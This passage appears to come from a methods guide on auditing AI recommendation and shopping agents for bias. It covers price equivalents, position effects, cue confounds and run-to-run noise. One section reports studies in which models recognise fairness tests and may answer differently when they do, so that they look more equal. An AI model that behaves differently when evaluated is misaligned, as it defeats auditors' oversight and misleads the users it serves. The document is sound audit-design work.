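The conversion makes sense only if a higher price always lowers the chance of selection, so Gillani and Baig checked this before calculating anything. It also assumes that every dollar has the same effect, but the first $50 of fee increase lowered the chance of selection by 14.5 points and the second $50 by only 5.6. A female name is worth about $9 at the first rate and about $23 at the second. The $157 for a better rating is an extrapolation, because fees in the experiment varied by only $100.

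The figures also depend on the patient's situation. A female name was worth $31 a visit when the patient was new in town and about $2, statistically indistinguishable from zero, when the patient was uninsured. The models gave the fee much more weight for the uninsured patient, which shrinks every dollar figure. The same rating improvement was worth $366 for the newcomer and $47 for the uninsured patient. An auditor who publishes a single dollar figure should say which users it averages over.

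A second method finds the canceling price directly. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) gave models a choice between two matched products, added a sales sentence to one, and raised that product's price until the models chose it only half the time. They ran 113,472 trials on seven models, with headphones and coffee machines. At equal prices, GPT-4o always chose headphones described as a best seller with over 10,000 customers, and it chose headphones with an extra neutral sentence almost as often. But the best-seller claim offset a premium of about 13%, or $17 on a $130 pair, while the neutral sentence offset only about 2%.

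Choice rates can rank cues in the wrong order. GPT-4o chose products marked as scarce 95% of the time at equal prices, and products with the text "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" 72% of the time when the rival's text instead gave the share who return it. But scarcity was worth 1.6% of the price, while the favorable wording was worth 22%.

None of these cues concerned discrimination, but the method would also work for owners' names. The auditor would give the owners of two otherwise identical roofing firms different names, then raise the favored firm's price until the agent picked each firm half the time. The price difference would measure the strength of the preference. This is most useful when the agent nearly always prefers one name, because the choice rate is then too close to its limit to show how strong the preference is.

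An agent that always picks the first option will look fair if the auditor alternates the order, because it will choose each firm half the time. A model that is barely sensitive to price will produce very large price equivalents even from weak cues. Amazon's Nova Micro chose the more expensive of two identical products 44% of the time when it cost 10% more, and its price equivalents for some cues exceeded 110%. Buecheler and colleagues therefore advise always running a price test without any cue alongside the main test. They also found that rewording the request changed the stronger results by up to eight points, so the method is better for ranking biases than for measuring their exact size.

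### A mock shop, and the effect of position

Profiles pasted into a prompt only loosely resemble shopping. For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built an online shop called ACES for AI agents to use. The agent opens a results page showing eight products in two rows of four, reads a screenshot, and puts one product in the cart. The researchers created 500 random arrangements for each of eight kinds of product, from staplers to washing machines. They shuffled the positions, altered prices, ratings and review counts, and added badges such as "Sponsored" and "Overall Pick".

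They analyzed the purchases with a conditional logit model. It gives each product j a utility U, which is a weighted sum of its attributes, and turns the utilities into probabilities:

P(j) = exp(U_j) / [exp(U_1) + … + exp(U_8)]

Each weight can be converted into a price change. Because the model uses the logarithm of the price, a seller who gains a feature with weight b can multiply the price by exp(−b / b_price) without losing sales. For Claude Sonnet 4, the weight of being in the top row was 1.224 and the weight of price was −1.623, so exp(1.224 / 1.623) = 2.13. A seller who moved up from the bottom row could raise the price by 113% and sell as much as before. The figure was 91% for GPT-4.1 and 17% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

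All three models favored the top row, but GPT-4.1 favored the first column and Claude Sonnet 4 the two middle ones. If Claude chose a product 4.5% of the time in the bottom right corner, it would choose it about five times as often near the middle of the top row. An "Overall Pick" badge raised a product's share from 10% to between 20% and 43%, depending on the model, while a "Sponsored" badge lowered it to 8% or 9%. Position still affected the agents' choices when they were told to disregard it, and when a plain text list replaced the page.

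Position also mattered in other experiments, but the best position varied. In *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?*, the companion to the physician audit, Baig, Gillani and Ali (2026) tested twelve models and found that first place on a list was worth about $12 a night on average. For one model, it was worth about ten times as much. In the experiment by Cherep and colleagues, GPT-4.1 Nano almost always bought the product shown first, while Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to choose the second.

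List order can seriously distort paired tests. In the physician audit, a card did 6.2 points worse in fifth place than in first, more than twice the effect of gender. An auditor who puts firm A first and firm B last in every request will mostly measure the list order. The auditor can avoid this by putting every version of a profile in every position equally often.

ACES also showed that an agent may buy only a few of the products on offer. When the researchers held the products fixed and shuffled only their positions, Claude Sonnet 4 bought one model of Fitbit 45% of the time, against about 25% for the other two models. Some stapler brands, including Amazon Basics and Arrow, got no purchases. An agent can therefore shut out a seller completely with no attribute like race involved, but this doesn't show exclusion as defined here, because the staplers differed in price, rating and much else.

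Changing the model version had effects just as large. While the researchers were writing up their results, Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release. The researchers reran the shop with identical products, and one Fitbit's share fell by 25 points. The preview version had slightly disfavored the top row, while the release favored it. An auditor who had tested the preview version for bias would have had to repeat the test on the release.

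A mock shop is well suited to checking that a test can detect a difference in the first place. Allouah and colleagues showed models eight products that were identical except that one had a rating 0.1 higher. GPT-4o failed to pick that product 72% of the time, while Gemini 2.0 Flash picked it every time. If an agent misses a difference that plain, a finding that it ignores owners' names may only mean that it isn't reading the listings closely. An auditor could use ACES to test for discrimination by putting the cue in the seller's name, but the agent would see only a results page and couldn't open product pages.

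### The step that invented profiles skip

All these experiments begin by giving the agent the provider, so they miss the earlier steps, where Pitenin's census suggested most businesses drop out. Baig and colleagues say they audit only the selection from a given set. They left out retrieval, the search for candidates, because it is opaque, differs between companies and tends to change over time.

This matters because the chances of passing the two stages, retrieval and selection, multiply:

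inclusion rate = P(agent finds the firm) × P(agent names it, having found it)

Suppose an agent finds white-owned firms in 20% of its searches and similar Black-owned firms in 10%, and recommends 40% of the firms it finds in either group. The inclusion rates are then 8% and 4%, but a swap test on supplied profiles would find no difference because it skips the search step.

Different factors can also affect the two stages. In the hotel experiment, a top rating raised the chance of selection by 31.6 points. In Pitenin's data, a venue's rating was associated with its position within an answer but not with whether it appeared in one. These results are consistent if rating matters mainly once a venue is under consideration.

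The invented profile is still partly defensible, for two reasons. First, bias in selection is harmful even if it isn't the only bias, because it affects every provider that is considered. Second, an experimenter can introduce the difference between providers earlier in the process. Cherep and colleagues built software that sits between an agent and a website and rewrites pages before the agent reads them. They tested it on an artificial shop, but it could also change only the owner's name on a roofer's page while an agent searches the real web, without altering the page for other visitors. This works for an agent that the auditor runs, but not for an assistant that fetches pages through its developer's own servers. It also can't show how the name affects search ranking, because the search engine has already indexed the original page.

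### Why not plant invented firms on the web?

The direct way to test the whole process would be to create websites for two fictitious roofers, identical except for the owners' names, and see which one assistants recommend. Résumé studies did something similar with employers, but a fake résumé takes a few minutes of one employer's time, whereas anybody can find a fake website. A homeowner with a leaking roof might call the number, and every recommendation of an invented firm takes a place from a real one. The pages may also remain in search indexes and training data after the auditor deletes them.

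The law also restricts inventing providers. Rules vary, but California makes it a misdemeanor to advertise construction work covered by its licensing law without a license. The US Federal Trade Commission's 2024 rule on reviews bars businesses from creating reviews by people who do not exist, and a roofer without reviews is unlikely to be recommended. A Google listing for an invented business would break Google's requirement that a business meet its customers in person. An invented doctor or financial adviser would be worse, because users could rely on the false credentials.

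Researchers have so far kept the material they invent out of public view. Baig and colleagues presented some hotels as search results from fictitious review sites, and chose site names that matched no real business. Buecheler and colleagues stipulated that every sales sentence was true of the product in the experiment. An auditor who alters a real firm's page should go further and never publish the altered version, because a false statement about the owner could damage the firm.

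Auditors can lawfully run tests on the live web by working with businesses that consent. For example, a roofing firm owned by a married couple with different surnames could truthfully list one partner as the contact for a month and then the other. If enough such firms took part, and half started with each kind of name, an auditor could separate the effect of the name from changes over time. Recruiting the firms would be slow. The test would also probably understate any bias, because other sites would still show both names.

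### Matching real providers

The remaining option is to leave the web as it is. An auditor can look for pairs of licensed roofers in the same city with similar ratings, prices and experience but owners of different ethnicities, send ordinary requests to an assistant, and compare how often it includes each firm. This tests the whole system that users encounter, from the first search to the final wording. But real firms never match completely, so any gap may come from a difference the auditor failed to record.

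Comparing the people an assistant names with the general population is not enough to show exclusion. Ibrahim and Zaki describe an earlier audit in which researchers asked chatbots 40,500 times for orthopedic surgeons in four cities, and the real surgeons among the answers skewed male and white. Most American orthopedic surgeons are white men, so the answers could skew this way without any exclusion.

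Ibrahim and Zaki's results on financial advisers show how much matching on one variable can change a comparison. Among the firms that their open-weight model recommended, 39.4% had a misconduct disclosure, compared with 5.1% of firms in the official register. The model favored large firms, which have more disclosures. Registered firms of the same sizes would have had a rate of 14.8%, so size alone explained more than a quarter of the excess, and matching on another variable might have explained more.

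Repeated recommendations can also mislead. The commercial model without search named disclosed firms 18.3% of the time, but only 9.0% when the researchers counted each firm once, because it kept naming the same few large companies. Similarly, hundreds of answers about three pairs of firms provide evidence about only those three pairs.

An audit's own procedure can distort the data used for matching. In Pitenin's data, venues with listed opening hours seemed to have about half the odds of being recommended. His procedure caused this. He had added 70 venues to the census because assistants mentioned them, and his software had not requested their opening hours. Pairing venues on this variable would have made the comparison worse.

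An auditor can reduce the problem by matching first on whatever best predicts inclusion. In Pitenin's data, providers with their own website had 1.9 times the odds of being recommended, and those that listed prices had 1.5 times the odds. Providers with more reviews and more mentions elsewhere on the web also had higher odds. But matching on reviews removes from the comparison the indirect disadvantage described earlier, in which customers review some owners' firms less often. An auditor should report the gap with and without matching on reviews, since the matched figure is closer to the agent's own reaction and the unmatched figure is closer to what the firms lose.

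Another reply doesn't depend on finding equal providers. The housing audit *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum* judges omissions by dominance. One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. If an assistant keeps naming Birch Roofing and leaves out Nguyen Roofing, which is cheaper, better rated and more experienced, the fact that the two aren't equal strengthens the case against the assistant. A hidden flaw in Nguyen's work could still explain that omission, but to explain the whole pattern, such flaws would have to outweigh all the recorded advantages in most of the pairs.

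The designs are most informative together. An auditor can copy the real profiles of a matched pair into a prompt, swap only the owners' names, and see whether the gap from the live test moves with the names. If it does, the agent is reacting to the name when it chooses. If the gap disappears, the cause lies in the search, in the firms' online coverage, or in some difference between the firms that the auditor did not match.

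## Pairs of users: testing who is treated differently

The argument's second premise, that only the attribute under test differs, is harder to satisfy when an auditor varies the user than when the auditor varies the provider. A roofer's name has no bearing on the quality of the roofer's work. But a user's identity can reach the agent through a name, dialect, address or stored profile, each of which also gives the agent other information. Users want some of the resulting differences in recommendations.

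### When a different answer is the right one

*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes personalization, in which a model adapts to a user's characteristics, from bias, a difference between groups on a question where group membership should not affect the answer. Here, unequal treatment means bias. It is hard to decide when group membership should not matter, and the agent's own explanation of its recommendations is little help. *Stereotype or Personalization?* (Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues, 2024) found that chatbots made racially stereotypical recommendations whether users stated their race or only hinted at it, and that the chatbots' replies obscured this when users asked.

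Both requests should state any need that might justify a different answer. If the answers still differ, that need can't be the reason.

If an assistant shows accessible hotels to a traveler who mentions her wheelchair, and a wider choice to one who doesn't, it is probably giving the first traveler what she wanted. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) notes that people often disclose a disability to get access rather than to express an identity. The auditor should therefore have both travelers ask for step-free access and a roll-in shower, and have only one mention a wheelchair. If the assistant then offers that traveler fewer hotels, or warns only her about traveling alone, it is treating her worse.

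The same fact can cause problems later if the assistant stores it. People usually decide separately for each new audience whether to disclose a disability, and an assistant with a memory takes that decision away from them. An auditor can test this by mentioning the wheelchair in one conversation and asking for an accountant in the next.

Suppose an assistant shows cheaper flats to a user with a foreign name. Even if recent immigrants earn less on average, her name doesn't tell the assistant whether she is one or what she earns, and the assistant could have asked. If it guesses wrong, she never sees flats she could afford and can't find out why. The auditor can run this test in two versions. In one, both users state the same budget, which shows whether the assistant overrides what a user has told it. In the other, neither states a budget, which shows what the assistant assumes from the name.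 *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment* uses a similar design, in which seven models recommend zip codes to home buyers of stated race, with and without further preferences.

In the third case, both users get the same advice, but one gets more hedging. Extra caution is reasonable if the agent knows less about that user's situation, or if a mistake would hurt that user more. If both users have given the same facts, the first reason doesn't apply, and the second depends on what the user wants. *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?* (2026) found that six models gave more cautious and avoidant social advice to users who disclosed that they were autistic. Autistic adults interviewed for the study found this helpful in some situations and patronizing in others, depending on their goals. In many such cases, stating the goal in both requests makes it clear whether the extra caution is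 justified. For example, advice to stay home doesn't help a user who has decided to go to a party and asks how to start a conversation there.

The rule fails when the attribute is relevant. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Yousefi, Aiersilan and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on four questions about quitting smoking, each preceded by one of twelve descriptions of the person asking. Every model named prescription drugs less often to 16-year-olds than to adults, by 32 to 67 percentage points. GPT-5.5 named them in 22% of answers to teenagers and 88% of answers to 40-year-olds. Some of this gap is medically justified, because US regulators have not approved the drugs for adolescents. But the US panel that issues guidance on preventive care says only that the evidence for adolescents is insufficient, not that the drugs harm them.

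Yousefi and colleagues propose a "factual floor", a set of core facts that every user should receive when relevant, while the model can still vary its tone and vocabulary. An instruction setting out such a floor narrowed the gap between teenagers and adults by 25 to 62 points. But it also told the models to name the drugs whatever the user's apparent age, and the researchers conclude that a defensible floor would have to take age into account. An auditor of recommendations could likewise decide in advance what every user should get, such as three eligible firms with their prices, and count only answers that fall short.

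### What each cue brings with it

Auditors can signal a user's group in several ways, and each cue changes something else about the request.

| Cue | Example | What else it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Name | A stored note that the user's name is Tyrone | Suggests class, age and region, and may signal race only weakly |
| Stated attribute | "I'm a Black man" | Gives a clear signal, but few people announce their race when they need a roofer, so the request looks odd |
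| Dialect | "I done had a leak for two days" | Rewrites the request, changing its grammar, formality and reading level |
| Earlier conversation | A past chat about converting a car to electric power | Adds length, topics and interests |
| Language | The same request in Spanish | Leads the agent to other web pages, and may make a Spanish-speaking firm the better answer |
| Location | A zip code | Changes which firms are close enough to be eligible |
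| Stored profile | Age, job, home town and past purchases | Combines many of the above |

An auditor can reduce some of these problems through the design of the test. Two addresses in different neighborhoods can lie within the service area of the same roofers, for instance, and a user who writes in Spanish can say that she also speaks English. Other problems remain even when the auditor is careful. In five of the six models that Yousefi and colleagues tested, users who claimed expertise received fewer facts than users who claimed none. But the 40-year-old expert was a lung doctor who smoked in secret, and the novice of the same age was an office manager who had smoked a pack a day for 15 years. The researchers say they can't attribute the difference to expertise.

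Tonneau and colleagues found that the type of cue used to signal a user's race affected models' answers more than the race it signaled. They used requests for advice about health, salaries and legal rights in which race and gender should not affect the answer. They signaled race and gender through names, earlier conversations and explicit labels, and also signaled race through dialect. They sent 14.8 million prompts to two small open models and GPT-5.2, then calculated how far each cue shifted the answer from the one given to the same prompt without a cue. These shifts correlated at 0.98 between Black and white users signaled by the same cue, but at only 0.66 between users of the same race signaled by different cues.

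The choice of cue can reverse an audit's conclusion. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, at least two cues gave clearly opposite results about which race did better. An auditor using a single cue would have found a gap in the opposite direction from the majority of cues in 32% of cases for race and 23% for gender.

Part of the reason is that GPT-5.2 rarely infers race from some cues. When the researchers asked it to infer the user's race, it identified 99% of explicitly labeled users as Black, but only 9% to 36% of users with names associated with Black Americans, depending on the list of names. The figure was about 10% for dialect and below 2% for earlier conversations. A name test can therefore find no gap because the model did not infer the user's group from the name.

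A cue can also change answers without signaling the group. OLMo 2, one of the small models, never inferred from African American English that a user was Black, yet the dialect changed its answers more than it changed the other two models' answers. It was apparently reacting to the grammar. Such a model would still serve speakers of that dialect differently, but the developer would need a different fix than for a reaction to race.

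These results come from yes-or-no answers and single numbers, so the details may not carry over to written recommendations. They support using several cues, reporting each one separately, and favoring cues that real users give. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024) reported that ChatGPT had access to the user's name in about 15% of chats at the time, often because its memory feature had stored it. The source of the name made little difference, as gender biases measured with names from memory and with names from user-written profiles correlated at 0.97.

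### Why name tests disagree

Most published name tests change the name of the person the model judges, such as a job applicant, rather than the name of the user. They are still relevant to testing users because they rely on the same cues, and their contradictory results show what else can affect the results of a paired test. For example, Gaebler and colleagues and the audit that Stanford HAI described found gaps in opposite directions, for which researchers have since offered several explanations.

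Results can differ with the age of the model. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models 24,024 pairs each of invented candidates for real job advertisements. The candidates in a pair were identical except for their names, and the model gave a yes-or-no decision on each. GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, accepted candidates with white-sounding names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with Black-sounding names. It accepted only the candidate with the white-sounding name in 953 pairs, and only the candidate with the Black-sounding name in 443. Every model released in 2024 or later either showed no significant gap or favored Black-sounding names, by up to 3.01 points. The results for gender followed a similar pattern.

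This explanation rests on a single old model, and it can't be complete. Lukk (2026) points out in *FairFund-Bench* that even audits of the same model, GPT-3.5, have reached opposite conclusions. In one audit he reviews, GPT-3.5 and a Llama model preferred women when choosing among several candidates, but assigned women lower salaries when assessing candidates one at a time.

Lukk suspected that the question format was responsible, and tested this on 14 models with 600 invented appeals for financial help. When models rated appeals one at a time on a five-point scale, they gave Black claimants 0.09 points more than white claimants, and Hispanic and Asian claimants had slightly smaller advantages. When models ranked appeals side by side, Asian claimants placed 0.067 positions below white claimants, and Black claimants had no advantage or disadvantage. All of these effects are small, and the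 reason a claimant needed money mattered several times more than race or gender.

Realistic detail also changes results. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) began with simple hiring tests in which several models, instructed not to discriminate, showed almost no bias. When they added a company's name, a description of its culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, gaps in interview rates of up to 12% appeared, all in favor of Black and female candidates.

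Results may also depend on whether a model reasons before answering. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that reasoning lowered some models' scores on a test of implicit bias, but warns that the models may just be better at that test. Auditors should therefore record the reasoning setting along with the model version, the wording and the cue.

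### Pain treatment and career advice

Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, asked models to act as a doctor, rate each patient's pain from 0 to 10 and decide whether to prescribe an opioid. Each case described a man or a woman from one of four racial groups, and either stated the patient's race or implied it through a name. Their two studies produced 58,080 responses. The larger one, which they ran in November 2026, covered 17 models in 24 configurations.

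The researchers found no pattern of models undertreating pain in minority patients, as doctors in the United States tend to do and as a model trained on medical writing might. They used a white man as the reference patient, and none of their 1,386 comparisons with him was significant after they corrected for the number of tests. Within individual models, six differences survived a less strict correction. All six favored Black patients and came from cases that stated the patient's race. On 50 cases written by a clinician, 237 of 238 differences in pain ratings were demonstrably smaller than a quarter of a point. The results for opioid decisions were less certain, and for some models the data could not rule out a gap of ten percentage points.

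Two details of this audit are useful for designing paired tests. In a pilot, the cases included the patient's own pain rating, and the models repeated that number between 61% and 100% of the time. A test built on those cases would have found equal treatment because the models were copying the rating instead of assessing pain. In the audit itself, one small model seemed to rate the pain of every other group slightly higher than that of white men, but nearly all of the gap came from one of the two names used for white men, Greg Baker. The gap almost vanished when the comparison used the other name, Todd Walsh. With only one name per group, the audit might have mistaken a reaction to a single name for a racial difference.

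The choice of model mattered more than the patient's identity. For the same white male patients, one model recommended the higher opioid dose in 6% of answers and another in 93%. But most of the models were small or inexpensive, and they had to answer in a fixed format with a one-sentence explanation. The audit can't show whether models treat patients alike in longer, conversational answers.

The other audit, *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues, 2026), measured tone. It sent each of 30 requests for career advice to GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 under eight identities that combined age, gender and whether the user was born in the United States or had immigrated. Neither model refused anyone, but GPT-4 used more hedging words, such as "might" and "perhaps", with younger men than with older women born in the United States. The difference was about one extra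 hedge every two or three answers. Llama's answers were less positive for older immigrant women than for younger immigrant men.

A count of recommendations would miss this kind of difference, but the evidence for it is weak. The researchers compared 28 pairs of identities on four measures for two models, 224 tests in all, and did not correct for the number of tests. If identity made no difference, about eleven of these tests would still pass the usual 5% threshold. The researchers also collected only one answer per request, so ordinary variation between answers could explain some of the gaps. They call the results exploratory. Both models were already old at the time of the test, and nobody has shown that current agents behave this way.

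### A test of 36 comparisons

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, asked whether the reversal Lukk found in charity appeals also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They took 12 invented applications for each domain and attached 40 names that signaled four racial groups and two genders. They sent 40,726 requests to three proprietary models (Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra) and two open-weight ones (Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3). The models rated applications from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions, and ranked applications in sets of four.

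The researchers planned 36 comparisons of Black, Hispanic and Asian names with white names, and of women's names with men's, across three domains and three formats. None was significant after correction. Their main test, fixed before they collected data, was whether the treatment of Black applicants in hiring reversed between rating and ranking. They found no sign that it did.

The researchers also tried to show how large a difference they could have missed. In hiring, the models rated applications with Black names 0.047 points higher than those with white names, about half the advantage that Lukk found. The researchers could rule out an advantage above 0.084 points. The rankings were too imprecise at first, so they added 3,000 requests. They could then rule out a penalty for Black applicants in hiring of more than 0.052 positions, smaller than the 0.067 that Lukk reported for Asian claimants.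 In lending and triage, the rankings remained too imprecise to rule out a penalty of that size.

In another check, the researchers inserted known disparities into the triage rankings to see whether their analysis would find them. It estimated a disparity of 0.50 at 0.48 and one of 0.25 at 0.19, both clearly above zero. Its estimates for disparities of 0.10 and 0.05 were 0.08 and 0.03, but their margins of error included zero. The method therefore reliably detected only disparities several times larger than those in dispute. The check is still worth copying because it shows when an analysis could never have found anything. It tests only the analysis, so it can't show whether the models would behave differently with real applicants.

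An application's place in the list had a larger estimated effect on its ranking than the name on it. The application listed first of four gained 0.11 positions, or 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest effect of any group was 0.049 standard deviations. The estimates are too uncertain to establish which effect is larger.

The researchers also report a mistake in their audit. When they reworded the instructions, the models seemed to rate Black applicants 0.32 points lower. But the schedule that assigned names had put Black names on weaker applications. Under the original wording, those applications had averaged 2.96 points, compared with 3.39 for applications with white names. When the researchers compared names on the same applications, the effect of the rewording shrank to 0.01 points. The second premise can therefore fail even in a careful audit because of how a computer program assigns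 names.

There are three possible reasons why Lukk's reversal did not reappear. Vohra and Ravikiran reran his charity appeals on their five models and got differences in the same directions as his, but with margins of error too wide to confirm them. This suggests that the reversal depends on something in the appeals themselves. Their rankings also allowed ties, which may have removed differences that appear when a model must put equal candidates in some order. Finally, the models may have inferred little from the names. The researchers did not measure this, but it is plausible because Tonneau's models inferred race from names at low rates.

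### If the model knows it is being tested

Paired tests have a more basic problem if models recognize them. The argument runs as follows:

1. The model can tell a bias test from an ordinary request.
2. When it recognizes a test, it answers differently from how it would answer an ordinary user.
3. The change makes its treatment of groups look more equal.
4. So equal treatment in a test that the model recognizes is not evidence of equal treatment of ordinary users.

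The first premise is well supported for the simplest tests. Vohra and Ravikiran showed each model its earlier request in a new session and asked what the request was for, once with a list of possible answers and once as an open question. The table shows how often the models called a request a fairness or bias test, and how often they ranked all four applications equal.

| Applications shown together | Ranked equal | Called a fairness test, open question | Called a fairness test, list of answers |
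|---|---|---|---|
| One application under names from four racial groups | 100% | 89% | 100% |
| One application under names from the same group, with different hobbies or neighborhoods | 100% | 89% | 100% |
| Applications of varied quality, names from four racial groups | 0% | 2% | 70% |
| Applications of varied quality, names from the same group | 0% | 5% | 74% |

As the last column shows, the models picked "fairness test" for 74% of requests in which no comparison between groups was possible, apparently because the list offered it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined models' internal activity instead. In all six models it tested, a simple classifier trained on that activity could distinguish evaluation prompts from ordinary ones, with accuracy above 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This shows that the information is present in the models, but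 not that they use it.

The most direct evidence for the second premise is an experiment in *Value Leakage* (2026), which added a sentence to each prompt saying that the prompt was part of a model evaluation. The sentence greatly reduced the measured bias in almost all of the models. This result may not hold for models that work out for themselves that they are being tested.

The main evidence for the third premise comes from Lukk, who asked models to divide $10,000 among several claimants. When the appeals were identical except for names signaling race, the typical model split the money equally every time. When the appeals also described different situations, it split the money equally in 2% of cases, and the average gap between white and other claimants rose from $36 to $121.

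But equal shares are also the correct answer for identical appeals. Lukk acknowledges this, but replies that a model that gives equal shares for that reason should not produce gaps once the comparison is less obvious. The second row of the table shows that the models also ranked applicants equal when they differed only in a hobby, which suggests that they were ignoring irrelevant details. Yet they described those requests as fairness tests just as often, so the experiment can't separate the effect of recognizing a test from the effect of identical content.

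The third premise can also fail in the other direction. In Young and Matthews's audit, the few reliable differences appeared where the case stated the patient's race, and they favored Black patients. Young and Matthews suggest, but did not test, that training teaches models to take special care when race is stated. If so, a test that states race could create a gap that ordinary users never encounter.

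The argument is therefore strongest against tests that show a model identical candidates side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran treat their own such tests as uninformative and base every ranking result on the disguised ones. Auditors have three ways to answer it:

- **Varied profiles.** The auditor gives the candidates different qualifications and rotates the names so that each group gets each profile and list position equally often. This lowered recognition to 2% in the open question. It needs many more requests, because differences in quality now add noise, and the open question counts only what the models volunteer.
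- **Placebo groups.** The auditor runs the same design with names that all come from one group, divided into arbitrary halves. Any "gap" between the halves shows how often the method finds differences that don't exist. A placebo can't reveal a model that hides its preferences, because there is no preference to hide.
- **Realistic requests.** The auditor adds the details that a real request would contain, as Karvonen and Marks did. The gaps they found may have appeared because the test was less recognizable. But a rule to accept only the top 10% also makes the decision closer, which gives a name more room to tip it.

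An agent is less likely to recognize a test of users, because the auditor normally sends each user's request in a separate conversation and the agent never sees the two names together. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked an open question about a request with a single application, no model described it as a fairness test. When they provided a list of answers, the share of responses that did so ranged from 10% to 96%, depending on the model. A homeowner called Tyrone who asks for a roofer should look even more ordinary than a single job application with instructions to return a number.

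A request can still reveal that it is a test, for instance by stating the user's race for no reason. More natural cues, such as a long history of past conversations, avoid this but introduce the other differences listed earlier. Tonneau and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between realism and isolation. An auditor can run one version with a plain label and one with a realistic history. A gap that appears in both is hard to attribute to a reaction to the test or a side effect of the history.

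## Separating a real difference from random variation

The argument's third premise requires the two conditions to differ by more than repeated runs of the same condition do. Repeated runs can differ a lot. Search Engine Journal's *AI Recommendations Change With Nearly Every Query* reports a test in which hundreds of volunteers ran 2,961 prompts on ChatGPT, Claude and Google's AI search for the research company SparkToro. The chance that ChatGPT or Google would return the same list of brands twice was below 1 in 100. An exact match is a strict standard, since one extra brand makes two lists differ, but the overlap figures given earlier also show a lot of variation.

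### Why the same request gives different answers

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. If a list of roofers could begin with Ace or Birch, a single random pick determines which comes first, and the model generates the rest of the answer based on that pick.

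A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favors likely tokens. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most likely token, yet repeated answers can still differ. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman, sent to a Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature 0, produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 matched for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

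The cause is rounding. Computers keep only so many digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes many users' requests in one batch, and the batch size affects the order of the additions. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny change in a total can change which one ranks higher, so the answer depends partly on how busy the service is. When the researchers rewrote the arithmetic so that batch size no longer mattered, all 1,000 texts were identical. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that such hardware effects are negligible for tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 but significant between 0.2 and 0.8, where several continuations are plausible.

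Temperature also has no effect on web search. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of this field, notes that setting the temperature to zero does not fix the search index or the pages a search returns. It cites an audit in which 9% to 28% of decisions changed between repeated runs at that setting. The engines also write new searches for every answer, according to *What Drives AI Citations* (2026). But search explains only part of the variation. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues compared pairs of ChatGPT answers that had used the same search query and cited the same websites. The lists in those pairs had an average similarity of only 0.82 on a scale where 1 means identical.

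The company may also route identical requests to different versions of a model, or include some of them in an experiment. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues sent each request 50 times. The model's label changed at least once in 101 of their 1,200 groups of 50, with no consistent effect on the answers. The researchers could not separate the remaining causes from outside the company. A paired test doesn't need to separate them, because the identical-request control measures their combined effect.

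Most of this variation is present within a single day. In *Don't Measure Once*, the sources cited in repeated answers overlapped by 0.32 to 0.43 within 24 hours and by 0.34 to 0.42 from one day to the next. Slower changes add to the variation over weeks. *What Drives AI Citations* found that within two weeks, 63% to 67% of the differences in how often an engine cited each page were repeatable. For ChatGPT, only 14% still held ten weeks later.

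### Why one pair proves nothing

Suppose an auditor sends the roofing request twice, once with the owner's name as A and once as B, and the firm appears only in the first answer. The table shows how often each possible result would occur under two assumptions. In the first, the name makes no difference and the firm is included 40% of the time. In the second, the firm is included 40% of the time under name A and 30% under name B.

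| Result of one pair | Same rate (40% and 40%) | Different rates (40% and 30%) |
|---|---|---|
| Named under both | 16% | 12% |
| Named under A only | 24% | 28% |
| Named under B only | 24% | 18% |
| Named under neither | 36% | 42% |

With no bias, the two answers disagree about the firm 48% of the time (24% in each direction). A pair is discordant when one answer names the firm and the other doesn't. With a real ten-point bias, 46% of pairs are discordant, so counting disagreements doesn't reveal the bias. Only the direction of the disagreement is informative, and a single pair is weak evidence. The result that looks like discrimination, in which the agent names the firm under A and omits it under B, occurs 28% of the time if the agent is biased and 24% of the time if it isn't.

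Auditors compare inclusion rates rather than single answers because a model can answer the same input differently each time. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) treats a model's answer to any input x as one draw from D(x), the distribution over all the answers it might give. The null hypothesis is that D(x) = D(x′), where x′ is the same input with one thing changed. Each rate also needs a confidence interval, as *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) argues for websites' shares of citations.

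### A procedure that measures the noise

A sound test follows these steps:

1. Write many requests, such as a leaking slate roof, storm damage and a quote for new gutters. For each one, prepare two versions that differ only in the cue.
2. Send each version several times. How many times depends on the size of the difference the auditor wants to detect.
3. Mix the two versions in time, in random order.
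4. Start every run from a fresh session with no history, at the same location and with the same settings.
5. Compare answers to the same version with each other (the identical-request control).
6. Compare answers to different versions, and see whether they differ by more than the control does.

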